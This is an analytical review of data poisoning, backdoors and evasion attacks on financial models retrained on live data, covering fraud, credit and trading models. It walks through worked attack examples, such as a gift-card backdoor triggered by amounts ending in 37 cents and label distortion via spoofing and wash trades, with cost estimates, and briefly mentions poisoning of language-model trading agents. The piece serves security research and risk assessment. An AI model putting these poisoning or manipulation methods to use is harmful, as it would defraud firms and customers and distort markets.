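# Data Poisoning and Backdoors in Financial Models Retrained on Live Data

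## How financial models are retrained, and how training data can be corrupted

Banks, payment companies, lenders and trading firms use statistical models to make more decisions than their staff could handle. A fraud detector scores a card payment before it goes through, a credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and a price forecaster predicts where a share or currency will move next. These models learn from past data, much of it produced by outsiders such as customers, merchants, borrowers and other traders. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a particular pattern appears and behave normally otherwise. Financial firms retrain many of these models repeatedly on fresh data, which gives attackers new opportunities to insert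 bad records and firms new opportunities to remove them.

### Why old models decay

A model trained last year relies on last year's patterns, which can change. Criminals change their methods, borrowers who looked safe at low interest rates start to default, and traders exploit a profitable pattern until it disappears. This is called concept drift, which *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) defines as a change over time in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given the inputs x.

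Monthly retraining helped a model catch more fraud in a test on payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, replayed nine weeks of transactions, 813 of them fraudulent, through two versions of the same decision-tree model, one trained once and the other retrained every month. With both set to block 5% of payments, the retrained version caught 4.1 percentage points more of the fraud. The gap widened to 9.2 points in the eighth week, during a coordinated burst of small frauds. Both versions still missed much of the burst because it was newer than the latest retraining.

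Models don't always decay, though. Dasari also examined a public set of 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of its 428 input features had shifted between the earlier and later halves, but the model's performance did not reliably fall. Inputs can change considerably while the patterns that indicate fraud stay the same.

### One update cycle

A payment company might retrain its fraud model once a month. Its systems log every payment with the amount, merchant, device and time. The company then labels each payment with the outcome that the model should learn to predict. If a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it (a chargeback), the payment counts as fraud. If nobody disputes it for long enough, it counts as legitimate. A training algorithm fits a new model to these labelled records, and staff test the model on records kept out of training. If it does well enough, it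 replaces the old model, and the next round of collection begins.

Banks may want more control over retraining. *ChequeMark* (2026), a framework for detecting fraudulent business cheque deposits, proposes a retraining process that nobody has yet deployed. The system would alert staff when average detection quality over 30 days fell more than 5% below its baseline, or when important inputs shifted. Once staff approved, it would pull 12 months of labelled data, retrain three models and test them on held-out records. A registry would list each version as "shadow" (scoring without acting), "production" or "retired".

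*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls this kind of alarm-driven updating "informed retraining", to distinguish it from periodic retraining on a fixed schedule. Dasari simulated 3,933 runs in which the old model stayed in use while its replacement was trained and deployed. When models stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule worked better than alarms after both sudden and gradual drift, but alarms worked better when old patterns kept returning. When models instead adjusted after every record, the choice of schedule made no practical difference. These runs used a simple linear model that was given the correct answer immediately after each prediction, and few lenders or card companies can expect to get answers that quickly.

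### When the labels arrive

A model that forecasts the price five minutes ahead gets its label five minutes later, but fraud labels for payments can take months. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay at the payment company Ant International for transactions made in April and May 2026. About 66% of the fraud and chargeback labels arrived within 30 days, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 98% within 120. These shares count only labels that had arrived by late October, so the true delays are slightly longer. A company that trains on month-old payments is therefore missing about a third of its fraud labels. It can wait for them and learn about new fraud late, or it can treat undisputed payments as legitimate and train the next model on some mislabelled fraud.

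Loan outcomes take even longer to learn, since a borrower can default years after signing. Dasari built a test from the records of the lender LendingClub and could use only the roughly 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018 whose final outcome was known.

A blocked payment can't produce a chargeback, so the company never gets a label showing whether it was right to block it. To avoid this problem, Ant International let its competing models score one business's payments for eight weeks without blocking any, then counted the frauds each model had ranked highly.

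### How often firms retrain

Public evidence on retraining schedules is patchy, and trading firms in particular tend to keep theirs private. Stripe, a payment processor, has described one of the fastest schedules. Finextra's press release *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* says that Stripe trains and evaluates new fraud models daily. The release covers a past version of the product, and it doesn't establish that Stripe deployed a new model every day.

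In its *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), the online lender Upstart reported launching two major model updates, M24 and M25, in a single quarter. Its *Letter to Shareholders* adds that the company updates its model throughout the year and only periodically highlights the major changes. Han and colleagues describe Ant International's previous fraud system as an "iteratively refitted" tree model but don't give the interval. The Coinbase study used monthly retraining to mirror production practice and assumed that labels arrive two weeks late.

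### What one model passes to the next

Two design choices determine how long an old record can affect a model. The first is the training window, which is the span of data used in each update. A rolling window drops old records, so a firm that trains on the last six months will no longer be using any January payments by the end of July. If the firm instead trains on its full history, old records remain but make up a shrinking share of the data. Upstart's training data passed 100 million repayment events 14 years after the company's founding, which suggests that it accumulated over a long period, though a company can store more data than it uses in any one update.

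The other choice is where training begins. Retraining from scratch starts with fresh parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and uses only the data now in the window. A warm start begins with the previous model's parameters, so a record that helped set them can still influence the model after leaving the window.

Firms still have good reasons to reuse parameters, mostly because labels are scarce. Han and colleagues first trained a network on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories, then adapted it to individual businesses. On a digital-wallet business with only 76 fraud examples, the adapted network placed 27.75% of the fraud in the riskiest 0.5% of payments, compared with 3.31% for the same network starting from random parameters. This method resembles the monthly warm start, except that the inherited parameters come from a shared base model instead of last month's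 detector. A firm that went back to the same base every month would discard its old labels but keep whatever the base had learned.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion in one example

Suppose a company handles a million payments a month and retrains its fraud model from scratch on the last six months of records. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments, so roughly 6,000 of the six million records would be fraudulent. The other figures here are invented. The records include 300 payments of one recognisable type, gift cards bought at night from a new device. Of these, 200 are fraudulent, so the model learns a fraud rate of about 67% for the type. The company blocks any payment with a predicted fraud rate above 50%.

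A fraudster now buys 600 gift cards at night from new devices, using legitimate cards, and disputes none of the payments. All 600 enter the data as honest purchases. The next model learns from 200 frauds in 900 payments, a rate of 22%, and stops blocking this type of payment. This is data poisoning, and it's cheap because the fraudster keeps the gift cards. The poisoned share, the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls, is only about 0.01%, but it includes two thirds of the records relevant to this decision. Real detectors weigh hundreds of features, so the arithmetic is never this simple, but a small poisoned share is weak reassurance when few records are relevant.

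To plant a backdoor, the fraudster could make every one of those 600 amounts end in 37 cents. A flexible enough model may then learn that night-time gift card purchases from new devices are risky unless the amount ends in 37 cents. That ending is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. The model still blocks ordinary fraud of this type, so the company's usual performance figures barely change. Later the fraudster returns with stolen cards and makes payments ending in 37 cents. If 850 of 1,000 such payments pass, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, is 85%. This rate needs to be compared with a baseline, because a clean model might pass some of the same payments. If a clean model would have passed 300 of them, the backdoor accounts for only 55 of the 85 percentage points.

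According to the attack catalogue published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that screens advertisements, where the attack fails if the attacker poisons the training data but can't submit an advertisement containing the trigger. Similarly, someone who plants a trigger in loan records must also be able to submit an application containing it, or have someone else do so.

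An evasion attack manipulates the input to a finished model without affecting how the model learns. Han and colleagues traced a real payment history in which a user switched cards after one rejection, then switched both card and device after another. The third attempt went through 120 seconds after the first, though the model had not changed. Evasion can even help the defender when the model is retrained, because once the cardholder disputes the payment, it enters the next training set with a fraud label.

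### What the attacker can touch

The fraudster in the example could only add records. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes this situation as an attacker injecting n_p poisoned points into n clean ones. The model trains on n + n_p points, and the poisoned share is n_p / (n + n_p). This append-only attacker never reads or edits stored records and doesn't need to break in, because making payments, placing orders or applying for loans adds new records.

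Control over labels is separate from control over examples, and in finance it varies by attacker. NIST uses the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the adversary supplies examples but can't choose their labels. Someone who buys a gift card and doesn't dispute the charge has in effect labeled that one purchase legitimate. Merchants can influence more labels. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, its fraud model incorporates merchants' feedback when they mark payments as fraudulent. For a price-forecasting model, the label is the later market price, which a trader can influence but not set directly.

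An insider or intruder with deeper access might rewrite stored labels, alter the training code or change the model's parameters directly. NIST calls the last of these "model poisoning". It arises most often in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of customer records.

The access an attack requires affects how its results should be read. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Gallagher and colleagues on stock and futures prices. Gallagher's team ranked the training examples by profitability and swapped the buy and sell labels on the least profitable tenth, which raised trading losses by more than 130%. An outsider who can only place orders could not carry out this attack, because it requires changing labels inside another firm's database.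 The risk framework of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, counts altered labels, misleading data fed to continuously learning systems and compromised outside data feeds as data poisoning, although each requires a different kind of access.

The closest parallel in NIST's catalogue to the append-only case comes from industrial plants. Operators often retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation because sensor readings drift as equipment ages. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, so that the retrained detector misses the real attack.

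### Effects during an attack and after it

Suppose the fraudster keeps buying gift cards every month, and the company keeps letting the stolen-card purchases through. This is a sustained effect, which is manipulation that lasts while the attacker keeps adding poisoned data. A residual effect is whatever remains after the attacker stops.

In the example, the purchases end in June. The company retrains from scratch at the end of each month on the latest six months of data, so the December model is the first trained without the attacker's records, and any direct effect of those records ends then. The effect could last longer if the company instead started each retraining from the previous model's parameters (a warm start) or kept adding new data without dropping the old.

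Writers use "persistent" both for effects that last while the attacker keeps poisoning the data and for effects that remain after the attacker stops, sometimes within one work. Zeng and colleagues write that injected records cause biases that "survive multi-round updates", but in the gradual attack they describe, the attacker injects new records in every round. They also write that the change made by a backdoor in federated learning "persists even if the attacker leaves", which is a much stronger claim. Testing it requires stopping the attack, continuing to update the model on clean data, and measuring the attack success rate after each round.

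## Three views on whether continuous updating makes manipulation last

Few tests have measured whether manipulation lasts in continuously updated financial models, so people who disagree about it argue mostly from mechanisms and from experiments on other kinds of data. Some researchers think continuous updating makes manipulation last, because each cycle adds more poisoned data to a model that earlier poisoning has already distorted. Others think updating removes the manipulation, because clean data keep arriving and override its effects. Still others doubt that the question comes up often, because most attackers can't reach the training data or can't afford to change enough of it.

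### The case that manipulation accumulates

The fullest argument for persistence in finance comes from Zeng and colleagues. Their survey of attacks on "continuously operated financial AI pipelines" divides a model's life into training and updating, deployment, and operation with monitoring and feedback. Across those stages, they sort attacks into 17 subtypes, from flipped labels to deepfakes used against identity checks. They argue that earlier general reviews of attacks on machine learning leave out continuous retraining and the cost of acting in a market, while earlier reviews of security in finance mostly treat AI as a tool for defence.

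Zeng and colleagues argue that manipulation can persist because each update builds on the previous model. Many systems update by fine-tuning, a form of warm start, so an attacker who adds a few bad records per round can gradually shift the boundary between the payments a model passes and the ones it blocks, with each shift too small to set off an alarm. Financial systems also "continuously reuse model outputs as future inputs", so a biased decision affects the records used to train later models. Once a false association is in the model's parameters, they write, it is "notoriously difficult to isolate and remove".

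Poison can also build up without visibly changing the model's decisions at first. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack on models that learn from a live stream. Over many updates, the attacker makes the model more sensitive to one particular batch of data. The attacker then sends that batch, and performance collapses in a single update, before anyone monitoring the system can step in. If this worked on a fraud model, months of steady performance figures would be poor evidence of safety.

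This attack would be hard to carry out from outside the bank, though. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) notes that the attacker interacts with the training process and adjusts the data to the model's current state, but a cardholder can't see how the parameters of a bank's model change.

Practitioners have also listed continuous learning as a risk. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), which reached its third version on 26 October, is a catalogue of risks and countermeasures written by the foundation's members, who include Capital One, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley, according to Banking Dive. Under the heading "Continuous Learning Exploitation", FINOS warns that if a firm's checks on new data are inadequate, fraudsters can "systematically feed misleading information" to skew credit-scoring or trading models, and the damage may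 stay hidden until a major failure. The framework is mainly about generative AI, and this entry gives no estimate of how often such attacks happen or how long their effects last, so it is mainly evidence that people in the industry find them plausible.

Zeng and colleagues offer more evidence, but little of it on this point comes from finance. Among forms of data poisoning, they give the highest priority to injected records, because an attacker needs only a few and the resulting drift can be slow. The four studies they discuss on injection used standard image sets, photographs of faces, synthetic points on a plane, and usage records from cloud services. They infer that the methods would transfer to credit and fraud models, which may be right, but none of the four studies tested this.

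The survey acknowledges that private data and systems make results hard to reproduce, that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, and that "persistent manipulation across updates remains insufficiently understood". It covers economics and regulation only where they limit what an attacker can do, so it explains how an attack might persist but not whether it would be profitable.

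### The case that fresh data wash it out

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, objected that most backdoor research assumes a model that never changes after training. Their own reasoning starts from what training tries to minimise. If α is the poisoned share, then training during the attack minimises

L_mix = α·L_p + (1 − α)·L_clean

Here L_clean measures the model's errors on honest records, and L_p measures how far its outputs on triggered records are from the output the attacker chose. Both terms affect the same parameters. When the attacker stops, α falls to zero and only L_clean remains. Each further round of fine-tuning then moves the parameters towards values that fit honest data, with no new poisoned records to reinforce the hidden rule.

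Li and colleagues proved a version of this for bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, and observed backdoors fading in image classifiers. They also found that backdoors faded faster when the incoming data changed more, because the parameters had further to move. This reverses one of the accumulation arguments, since the constant change that forces a firm to keep retraining, and so to keep admitting new records, may also erase the old poison.

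A firm that retrains from scratch on a rolling window doesn't need this theory, because poisoned records drop out on schedule. The theory matters for warm starts, but there it relies heavily on the loss being bowl-shaped, with only one minimum. A large neural network has many parameter settings that do about equally well on honest data, and some of them may keep the backdoor. If no honest record contains the trigger, minimizing L_clean doesn't directly remove the hidden rule, which then fades only as a side effect of other changes. A backdoor with a common trigger is less likely to last. In the gift card example, some ordinary frauds will happen to end in 37 cents, and once they arrive with fraud labels, they directly contradict the rule.

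Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, started from the same observation but reached a more worrying conclusion. In their tests, three well-known backdoor attacks on an image classifier failed after it had learned two or three more tasks, which they attributed to the large parameter changes each new task caused. But some neurons hardly changed from task to task, so they designed backdoors that rely on those neurons.

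The attackers in this work need far more access than a customer has. One tampers with the code that calculates the model's errors during training, and the other controls the whole training run for one task. The results are evidence against any claim that updating always removes backdoors, but they don't show that someone who can only make payments could plant one that lasts.

Li and colleagues' main results concern an attacker who poisons the data once, but they also report that a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker keeps poisoning later updates. Zeng and colleagues mostly have this second kind of attacker in mind when they discuss gradual drift. Both teams could therefore be right, since the effects could be serious while the poisoning continues and fade soon after it stops.

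### The case that access and cost matter more

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker". About 72% of respondents said their training data were not accessible, and under 7% said the data were public. Fewer than 5% reported that outsiders could reach both the training data and the model's later inputs, as a backdoor attack requires.

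Academic researchers tend to assume that attackers control much more of the training data. In an earlier review that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, the attacker altered 10 to 30% of the training data in 13 of 16 papers on poisoning and 20 of 32 on backdoors. For a company with a million monthly payments, an attacker would have to supply 100,000 of them to reach 10%. Grosse and colleagues add that attackers weigh costs against benefits, so an attack that succeeds in a laboratory but costs more than it earns is unlikely to happen.

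This is a fair complaint about the research, but the survey applies only loosely to finance. Only 4.8% of respondents, about 13 people, worked at companies in finance or insurance. The survey also counts clients, like employees, as people inside the company, and the fraudster buying gift cards is a client. A payment company could truthfully answer that no outsider can open its training database, even though every purchase adds a row to it. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to tamper with public data before a company collects them. Among respondents whose training data were closed, 10% took more than three quarters of those data from public sources. The researchers also found that the basic assumptions behind poisoning and backdoor attacks sometimes hold in practice.

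In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) described trading data as "extremely dynamic, unpredictable, and heavily monitored by law enforcement agencies", and said that attack methods that succeed in other fields may therefore fail in trading. The market may change before an attacker has worked out what to alter. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) listed further obstacles to an attack through the order book, an exchange's record of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The attacker has to limit the cost of the orders and the chance of detection without knowing future prices or much about the victim's model.

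Neither team thought these obstacles were decisive, and both fooled trading models in tests on historical data. Nehemya and colleagues concluded that the risk was "significantly higher than expected", although their attacker had to control or intercept the data that a broker sends to traders. Goldblum and colleagues considered the idea that models trained on noisy data should withstand small disturbances. Their models handled random orders well, but not carefully chosen ones.

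All of these were evasion attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoning. Speed is probably less of an obstacle for poisoners, because their trades can stay in a training window for weeks or months, but volume is probably more of one, because everyone else's trades dilute theirs. *Adversarial trading* (2021), which used a simulated order book, draws the opposite conclusion from the same features of the market. It calls financial markets "especially exposed" because they produce so much data and rely so heavily on algorithms.

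In 1991 Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that manipulating prices by trading largely deters itself, because someone who buys enough to push a price up must eventually sell, which pushes it back down. Critics replied that manipulation does move prices and can sometimes make money, for instance if prices react more to the buying than to the selling. The self-deterrence argument is also incomplete for poisoning, because an attacker can accept a loss on the trades if misleading the model earns them more than they lose.

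Surveillance does not keep markets free of manipulation either. In WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan professor who studies AI in economics, calls manipulation "already a very prevalent practice" and expects people to use AI to enhance it. He was talking about manipulating markets, not training data, but a model that learns from market prices will also learn from manipulated prices.

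### The questions that separate the views

The most basic disagreement is over whether someone with only a brokerage account, a payment card or a loan application can get enough of the right records into a firm's training data, and at what price. If hardly any such people can, lasting manipulation is mainly a worry about insiders, intruders and compromised data suppliers.

If outsiders can get poisoned data into the training set, the next question is whether its effect accumulates. Steady poisoning might distort a model more with every update, or its effect might level off once old poison leaves the training window as fast as new poison enters. A level effect could still be expensive, but the firm would face a constant cost instead of a growing one.

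Feedback matters because clean data can correct a model's error only if they include the cases the model gets wrong. A lender that wrongly refuses one type of borrower never learns that those borrowers would have repaid. The washout argument is weakest in such cases, however often the lender retrains its model.

Whether a backdoor's trigger survives is a separate question, because a backdoor can persist without affecting ordinary decisions. It is not yet known whether a backdoor planted in a financial model through ordinary records, without access to the training code, can outlast the updates that firms actually run. Li and colleagues studied image data that was poisoned only once, and Guo and colleagues gave their attackers control over part of training, so neither result shows whether this is possible.

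The remaining disagreements are about detection and removal. FINOS's warning applies to firms with inadequate checks, so how much it matters depends on whether good checks can tell poisoned data from unusual but honest behaviour. If Li and colleagues are right about financial models too, a firm that has shut out the attacker may only need to keep updating on clean data. If Zeng and colleagues are right, it may have to find the poisoned records and rebuild the model without them.

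## Can an attacker corrupt training data by trading?

Anyone with a brokerage account can add records to the data that trading firms use to build their models. Exchanges publish orders and trades to every subscriber, so a stranger's order can reach many firms' databases almost at once. We call this route the trading channel. What an attacker can achieve through it depends on which part of a record they need to change. Altering an input, such as the balance between buy and sell orders, can cost almost nothing, but altering the label usually means moving the market price, which could cost millions of dollars for a heavily traded share and a few thousand for a thinly traded one.

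### From an order to a training row

Suppose a trader offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.98 when the cheapest seller wants $100. The order waits in the order book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it, and the exchange announces each of these events in a data feed. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a feed becomes training data. ("Adversarial" here refers to a training method, not an attack.) Every submission, cancellation and execution is a time-stamped message, and replaying the messages rebuilds the book at any moment. In January and February 2026, Google's shares generated about 6.2 million messages a day. Only 1.3% of these were executions, so nearly all of them recorded traders placing or cancelling orders.

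A forecasting firm usually condenses this stream. It cuts the day into intervals and computes features for each one. A common feature is order imbalance,

I = (B − S) / (B + S)

where B is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy near the current price and S is the number they are offering to sell. Another is volatility, which measures how much the price has recently moved. The label comes from later prices, for instance the change over the next five minutes. The features and the label together make one training row.

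Firms also clean the data feed. Bismuth and colleagues dropped messages from outside trading hours and capped order sizes at 9,999 shares. Steps like these prepare the data for modelling, but they would not filter out an attacker's ordinary-looking orders.

### Cancelled orders, wash trades and real trades

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. If traders are offering to buy 1,000 shares and sell 1,000, the imbalance is zero. A spoofer who adds a buy order for another 1,000 raises it to 0.33, then cancels the order before anyone fills it. The spoofer needs enough money to back the order but spends nothing unless it is filled.

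The fake order changes the features but not the label, unless other traders respond to it. This makes spoofing better at weakening a real signal than at creating a false one. Suppose an imbalance of 0.33 normally comes before a price rise of 0.04%, but spoofers produce a quarter of all such imbalances, with no rise afterwards. A model trained on all these rows predicts a rise of only 0.03%.

To teach a model a false rule, the attacker has to make a pattern and an outcome occur together. The attacker could, for example, follow the fake orders with real purchases that push the price up. That is expensive, but a fund that already needs to buy a large block of shares could place a distinctive sequence of orders before each purchase. Its purchases would move the price anyway, so the fund would pay little extra to create the labels.

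Some models' training data is easier to corrupt because the attacker doesn't have to move the price. Bismuth and colleagues trained a model to predict the next message in the feed, so each message is the label for the messages before it. Someone who only places and cancels orders can therefore control some of such a model's labels as well as some of its inputs.

In a wash trade, a trader buys from an account that they or an accomplice control. The accounts' combined position doesn't change, but the data feed records a trade. Wash trades inflate volume and the number of trades, and in a quiet market they can also change the recorded price. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $9.975 and the best offer to sell is $10.025. If the last trade was at the lower price, one tiny purchase at the higher price raises the last traded price by 0.5%, though neither offer has changed. A firm that computes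 labels from last traded prices would record a rise. Using the midpoint between the two offers prevents this, but a small buy order at $10.02 would still raise the midpoint by more than 0.2%.

Real trades can change all of these quantities, including the label. They also leave the attacker holding shares whose price may fall.

### What it would cost to distort one row in a hundred

Suppose a model trains on one row of data for every five minutes of trading, labelled with the price change over the next five minutes. A US trading day gives 78 rows, so a 60-day training window gives 4,680. An attacker wants to distort 1% of the labels, or 47, by pushing the price up each time by one standard deviation of its usual five-minute change.

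A common rule of thumb for how far a purchase moves the price is

impact ≈ σ √(Q / V)

where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the value of the purchase and V is the value that normally changes hands in a day. The typical five-minute move is σ/√78. Setting the two equal gives Q = V/78, so the attacker must buy as much as the whole market normally trades in five minutes.

| | Heavily traded share | Thinly traded share |
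|---|---|---|
| Value traded per day | $8 billion (assumed) | $2 million (assumed) |
| Daily volatility | 1.70% | 4% (assumed) |
| Spread between best buy and sell offers | 0.0124% | 0.5% (assumed) |
| Price push needed per row | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Purchase needed per row | $103 million | $26,000 |
| Loss per row | $111,000 | $186 |
| Loss for 47 rows | $5.2 million | $8,800 |

The volatility and spread in the first column are Bismuth and colleagues' figures for Google in early 2026. The losses also depend on the assumption that the attacker pays the spread once per round trip and gives back half of the price push when selling. Actual losses could easily be several times larger or smaller. The gap of about 600 times between the two markets comes mostly from the difference in trading volume.

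If the attacker then sells the shares within the next five minutes, the sale pushes the price down and distorts the next row in the opposite direction. Selling slowly avoids this but exposes the attacker to market moves. On a $103 million holding, a normal day's price movement could mean a gain or loss of about $1.7 million, far more than the planned loss of $111,000.

Three things would make the attack cheaper. If the model predicts only "up" or "down", a small push is enough to change the label when the price would otherwise have ended near where it started, though the attacker can't know in advance when that will be. If the attacker's pattern is rare, 47 rows may be most of the rows that contain it, as with the gift cards earlier. A firm may also train one model on thousands of shares, mixing rows from thin markets with rows from busy ones. An attacker could then poison the rows from thin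 markets, which cost less to manipulate, and hope that the model applies the false rule to heavily traded shares too, but whether it would is an open question.

### When manipulation pays for itself

Economists have mostly asked whether a trader can profit from moving a price even when no model is misled. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl define price manipulation as a round trip (a series of trades in which purchases and sales cancel out) with a positive expected profit. They separate a trade's temporary effect on the price from its permanent effect. They prove that if the permanent effect doesn't vary over time, it must be proportional to the size of the trade. Otherwise, a trader could earn unlimited expected profits while the risk per dollar earned shrank toward zero.

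A small example with invented numbers shows why. A share costs $100, and buying one share raises the price by $1. A manipulator buys nine shares one at a time, at prices rising from $101 to $109, for a total of $945. If impact were proportional to the trade's size, selling all nine at once would push the price down by $9, to $100, and bring in only $900. If impact instead grows with the square root of the trade's size, the same sale pushes the price down by only $3, to $106, and brings in $954. The manipulator then makes $9 by buying the shares one at a time and selling them all at once.

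Researchers have often found that impact grows more slowly than trade size, which seems to suggest that real markets are open to this trick. Huberman and Stanzl suggest instead that these studies may have mistaken temporary impact for permanent impact or wrongly assumed that impact stays the same over time. Whether manipulation is possible also depends on how quickly impact fades. Gatheral (2009) reports in *Price manipulation in models of the order book* that if impact decays exponentially, manipulation is ruled out only if impact is proportional to trade size. Fast decay also makes poisoning harder, because a price push that fades before the firm records the label does not affect it.

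Even where manipulation is profitable in theory, it can be hard to profit from in practice. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) built a simulated market that was designed to be open to manipulation and let a learning agent practise in it 500 times. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one. With volatility set to match Microsoft's shares in April 2018, neither the agent nor methods given the market's exact equations made a statistically significant profit over 1,000 tests. The agent did make a significant profit when volatility was less than a fifth as high. The simulation contained no other traders who might have noticed the pattern and traded against it.

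For a poisoner, who can accept a loss on the trades, the attack is worthwhile if

G > L + pF

where G is what the attacker expects to gain from the misled model, L is the loss on the trades, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. Leave the penalty aside and suppose that the misled models overpay the attacker by 0.05% on the heavily traded share. Recovering $5.2 million would take about $10.5 billion of trades with those models, more than the share's entire daily turnover. On the thin share, even if the models overpaid by 0.5%, recovering $8,800 would take about $1.8 million of trades, nearly a full day's turnover. The thin market is cheap to corrupt, but there is also little money to win in it. An attacker who holds a large bet elsewhere, or who mainly wants to hurt a rival, faces a different calculation.

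### What the experiments let the attacker touch

The experiments most often cited as evidence of this danger mostly tested something else. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, studied forecasters that predict each value from a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x_t = θ_1 x_(t−1) + θ_2 x_(t−2) + … + θ_d x_(t−d)

In one of their examples, the forecaster weights yesterday's value by 0.5 and the previous day's by −0.6. With values of 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the forecasts are 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. Each forecast is an input to the next, so changing one past value affects the whole series of forecasts. Raising Tuesday's value by 0.1 raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.05 but lowers Thursday's by 0.035 and Friday's by 0.0475.

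Alfeld and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, using five past values, to US natural gas prices from 2014. Their attacker could only increase past values, by a total of 0.1 in price units, and wanted the ten-day forecast to show either two spikes or two dips of 0.15. The attack produced both spikes and the second dip but largely missed the first dip. Zeng and colleagues misread the 0.1 limit as 10%. Despite the paper's title, this was an evasion attack, because the forecaster's model was fixed. The attacker knew the model exactly and saw all the past values before changing any of them. That fits a company misreporting its own figures better than a trader, who has to act before knowing tomorrow's price.

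Goldblum and colleagues tested an attack closer to what a trader can do, because their attacker only placed orders. They replayed Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019 and added the attacker's orders. The models read 60 seconds of data and predicted whether a size-weighted average of the prices in the book would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Without the attack, the models were right 34 to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An attacker who knew the model and the coming minute of market data could cut one Ford model's accuracy from 37% to 7% with orders worth about $24,000. Random orders worth more than $2 million reduced it by about three percentage points.

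Real traders can't see the next minute of market data, so Goldblum and colleagues also prepared fixed sequences of orders on one model and used them against other models, on data the attacker had not seen. The orders made up about 1% of the Ford order book and changed between 9.5% and 40% of the relevant correct predictions to the one the attacker wanted, depending on the models involved. The method barely worked on Nvidia because, at about $180 a share compared with $9 for Ford, each added share was too coarse an adjustment.

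If the victim later retrained on the recorded orders, this evasion attack might backfire. The labels would come from the prices that followed, so the training data would contain many examples of the attacker's pattern without the price move it was meant to suggest. The replay can't test this, because the traders in the historical data could not react to the new orders.

Nehemya and colleagues got higher success rates with an attacker who controlled the price feed itself and altered prices by an average of 0.02%. The same small pattern of changes, prepared in advance, made three kinds of model predict a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Half the test cases were rises, so a clean model equally good at both outcomes would have predicted a rise about half the time. Success generally declined over six weeks of later data and was lowest in a week of sharp market falls. A change of 0.02%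 is less than twice Google's usual spread, so a trader could move the price that far, but it would be much harder to make the price follow a planned pattern every minute while others trade.

In one test of defences, Nehemya and colleagues retrained a model on data that included altered records with correct labels. When these made up 40% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. An attacker who could add that many altered records to a firm's training data would therefore do some damage without changing any labels, although 40% is far more than a trader could plausibly supply in a busy market.

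Of these experiments, only the label-swapping attack described earlier corrupted training data, and no outside trader could carry it out. In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify 30-day windows of daily Google share prices as "buy" or "sell" based on the price 14 days later. Swapping a tenth of the labels turned a $2,748 profit into a $915 loss in a trading simulation.

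The attack cut profit by 133%, turning a gain into a loss. Zeng and colleagues' survey, cited earlier, wrongly describes this as a rise in losses of more than 130%. The confusion may come partly from the model's error score, which is technically called "loss" and also rose, from 2.65 to 5.8. Accuracy barely changed, because the attack targeted the costliest decisions and accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A firm that checks new models mainly by their accuracy could therefore miss such an attack. But Gallagher and colleagues see insiders and network breaches as the realistic threats. The square-root rule suggests that an attacker would have to buy about as much Google stock as the whole market trades in two weeks to flip a typical one of these labels by trading.

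A more direct test would let an attacker trade in a simulated market, retrain other traders on the resulting data, and measure their losses after each update. Recent studies have covered parts of this test. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a manipulator, but no other model learned from the prices it moved. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tested compliance controls on automated traders against attackers based on search and learning. It cites earlier work by Byrd, who trained a trader that discovered spoofing and a recogniser that discouraged it. Attacks on trading agents built from language models have mostly used methods other than trading. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), the attacker planted false web content or tampered with an agent's instructions, and in *TradeTrap* (2025), the attacker altered the agents' stored records of their holdings.

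### Could a forecast crash cause itself?

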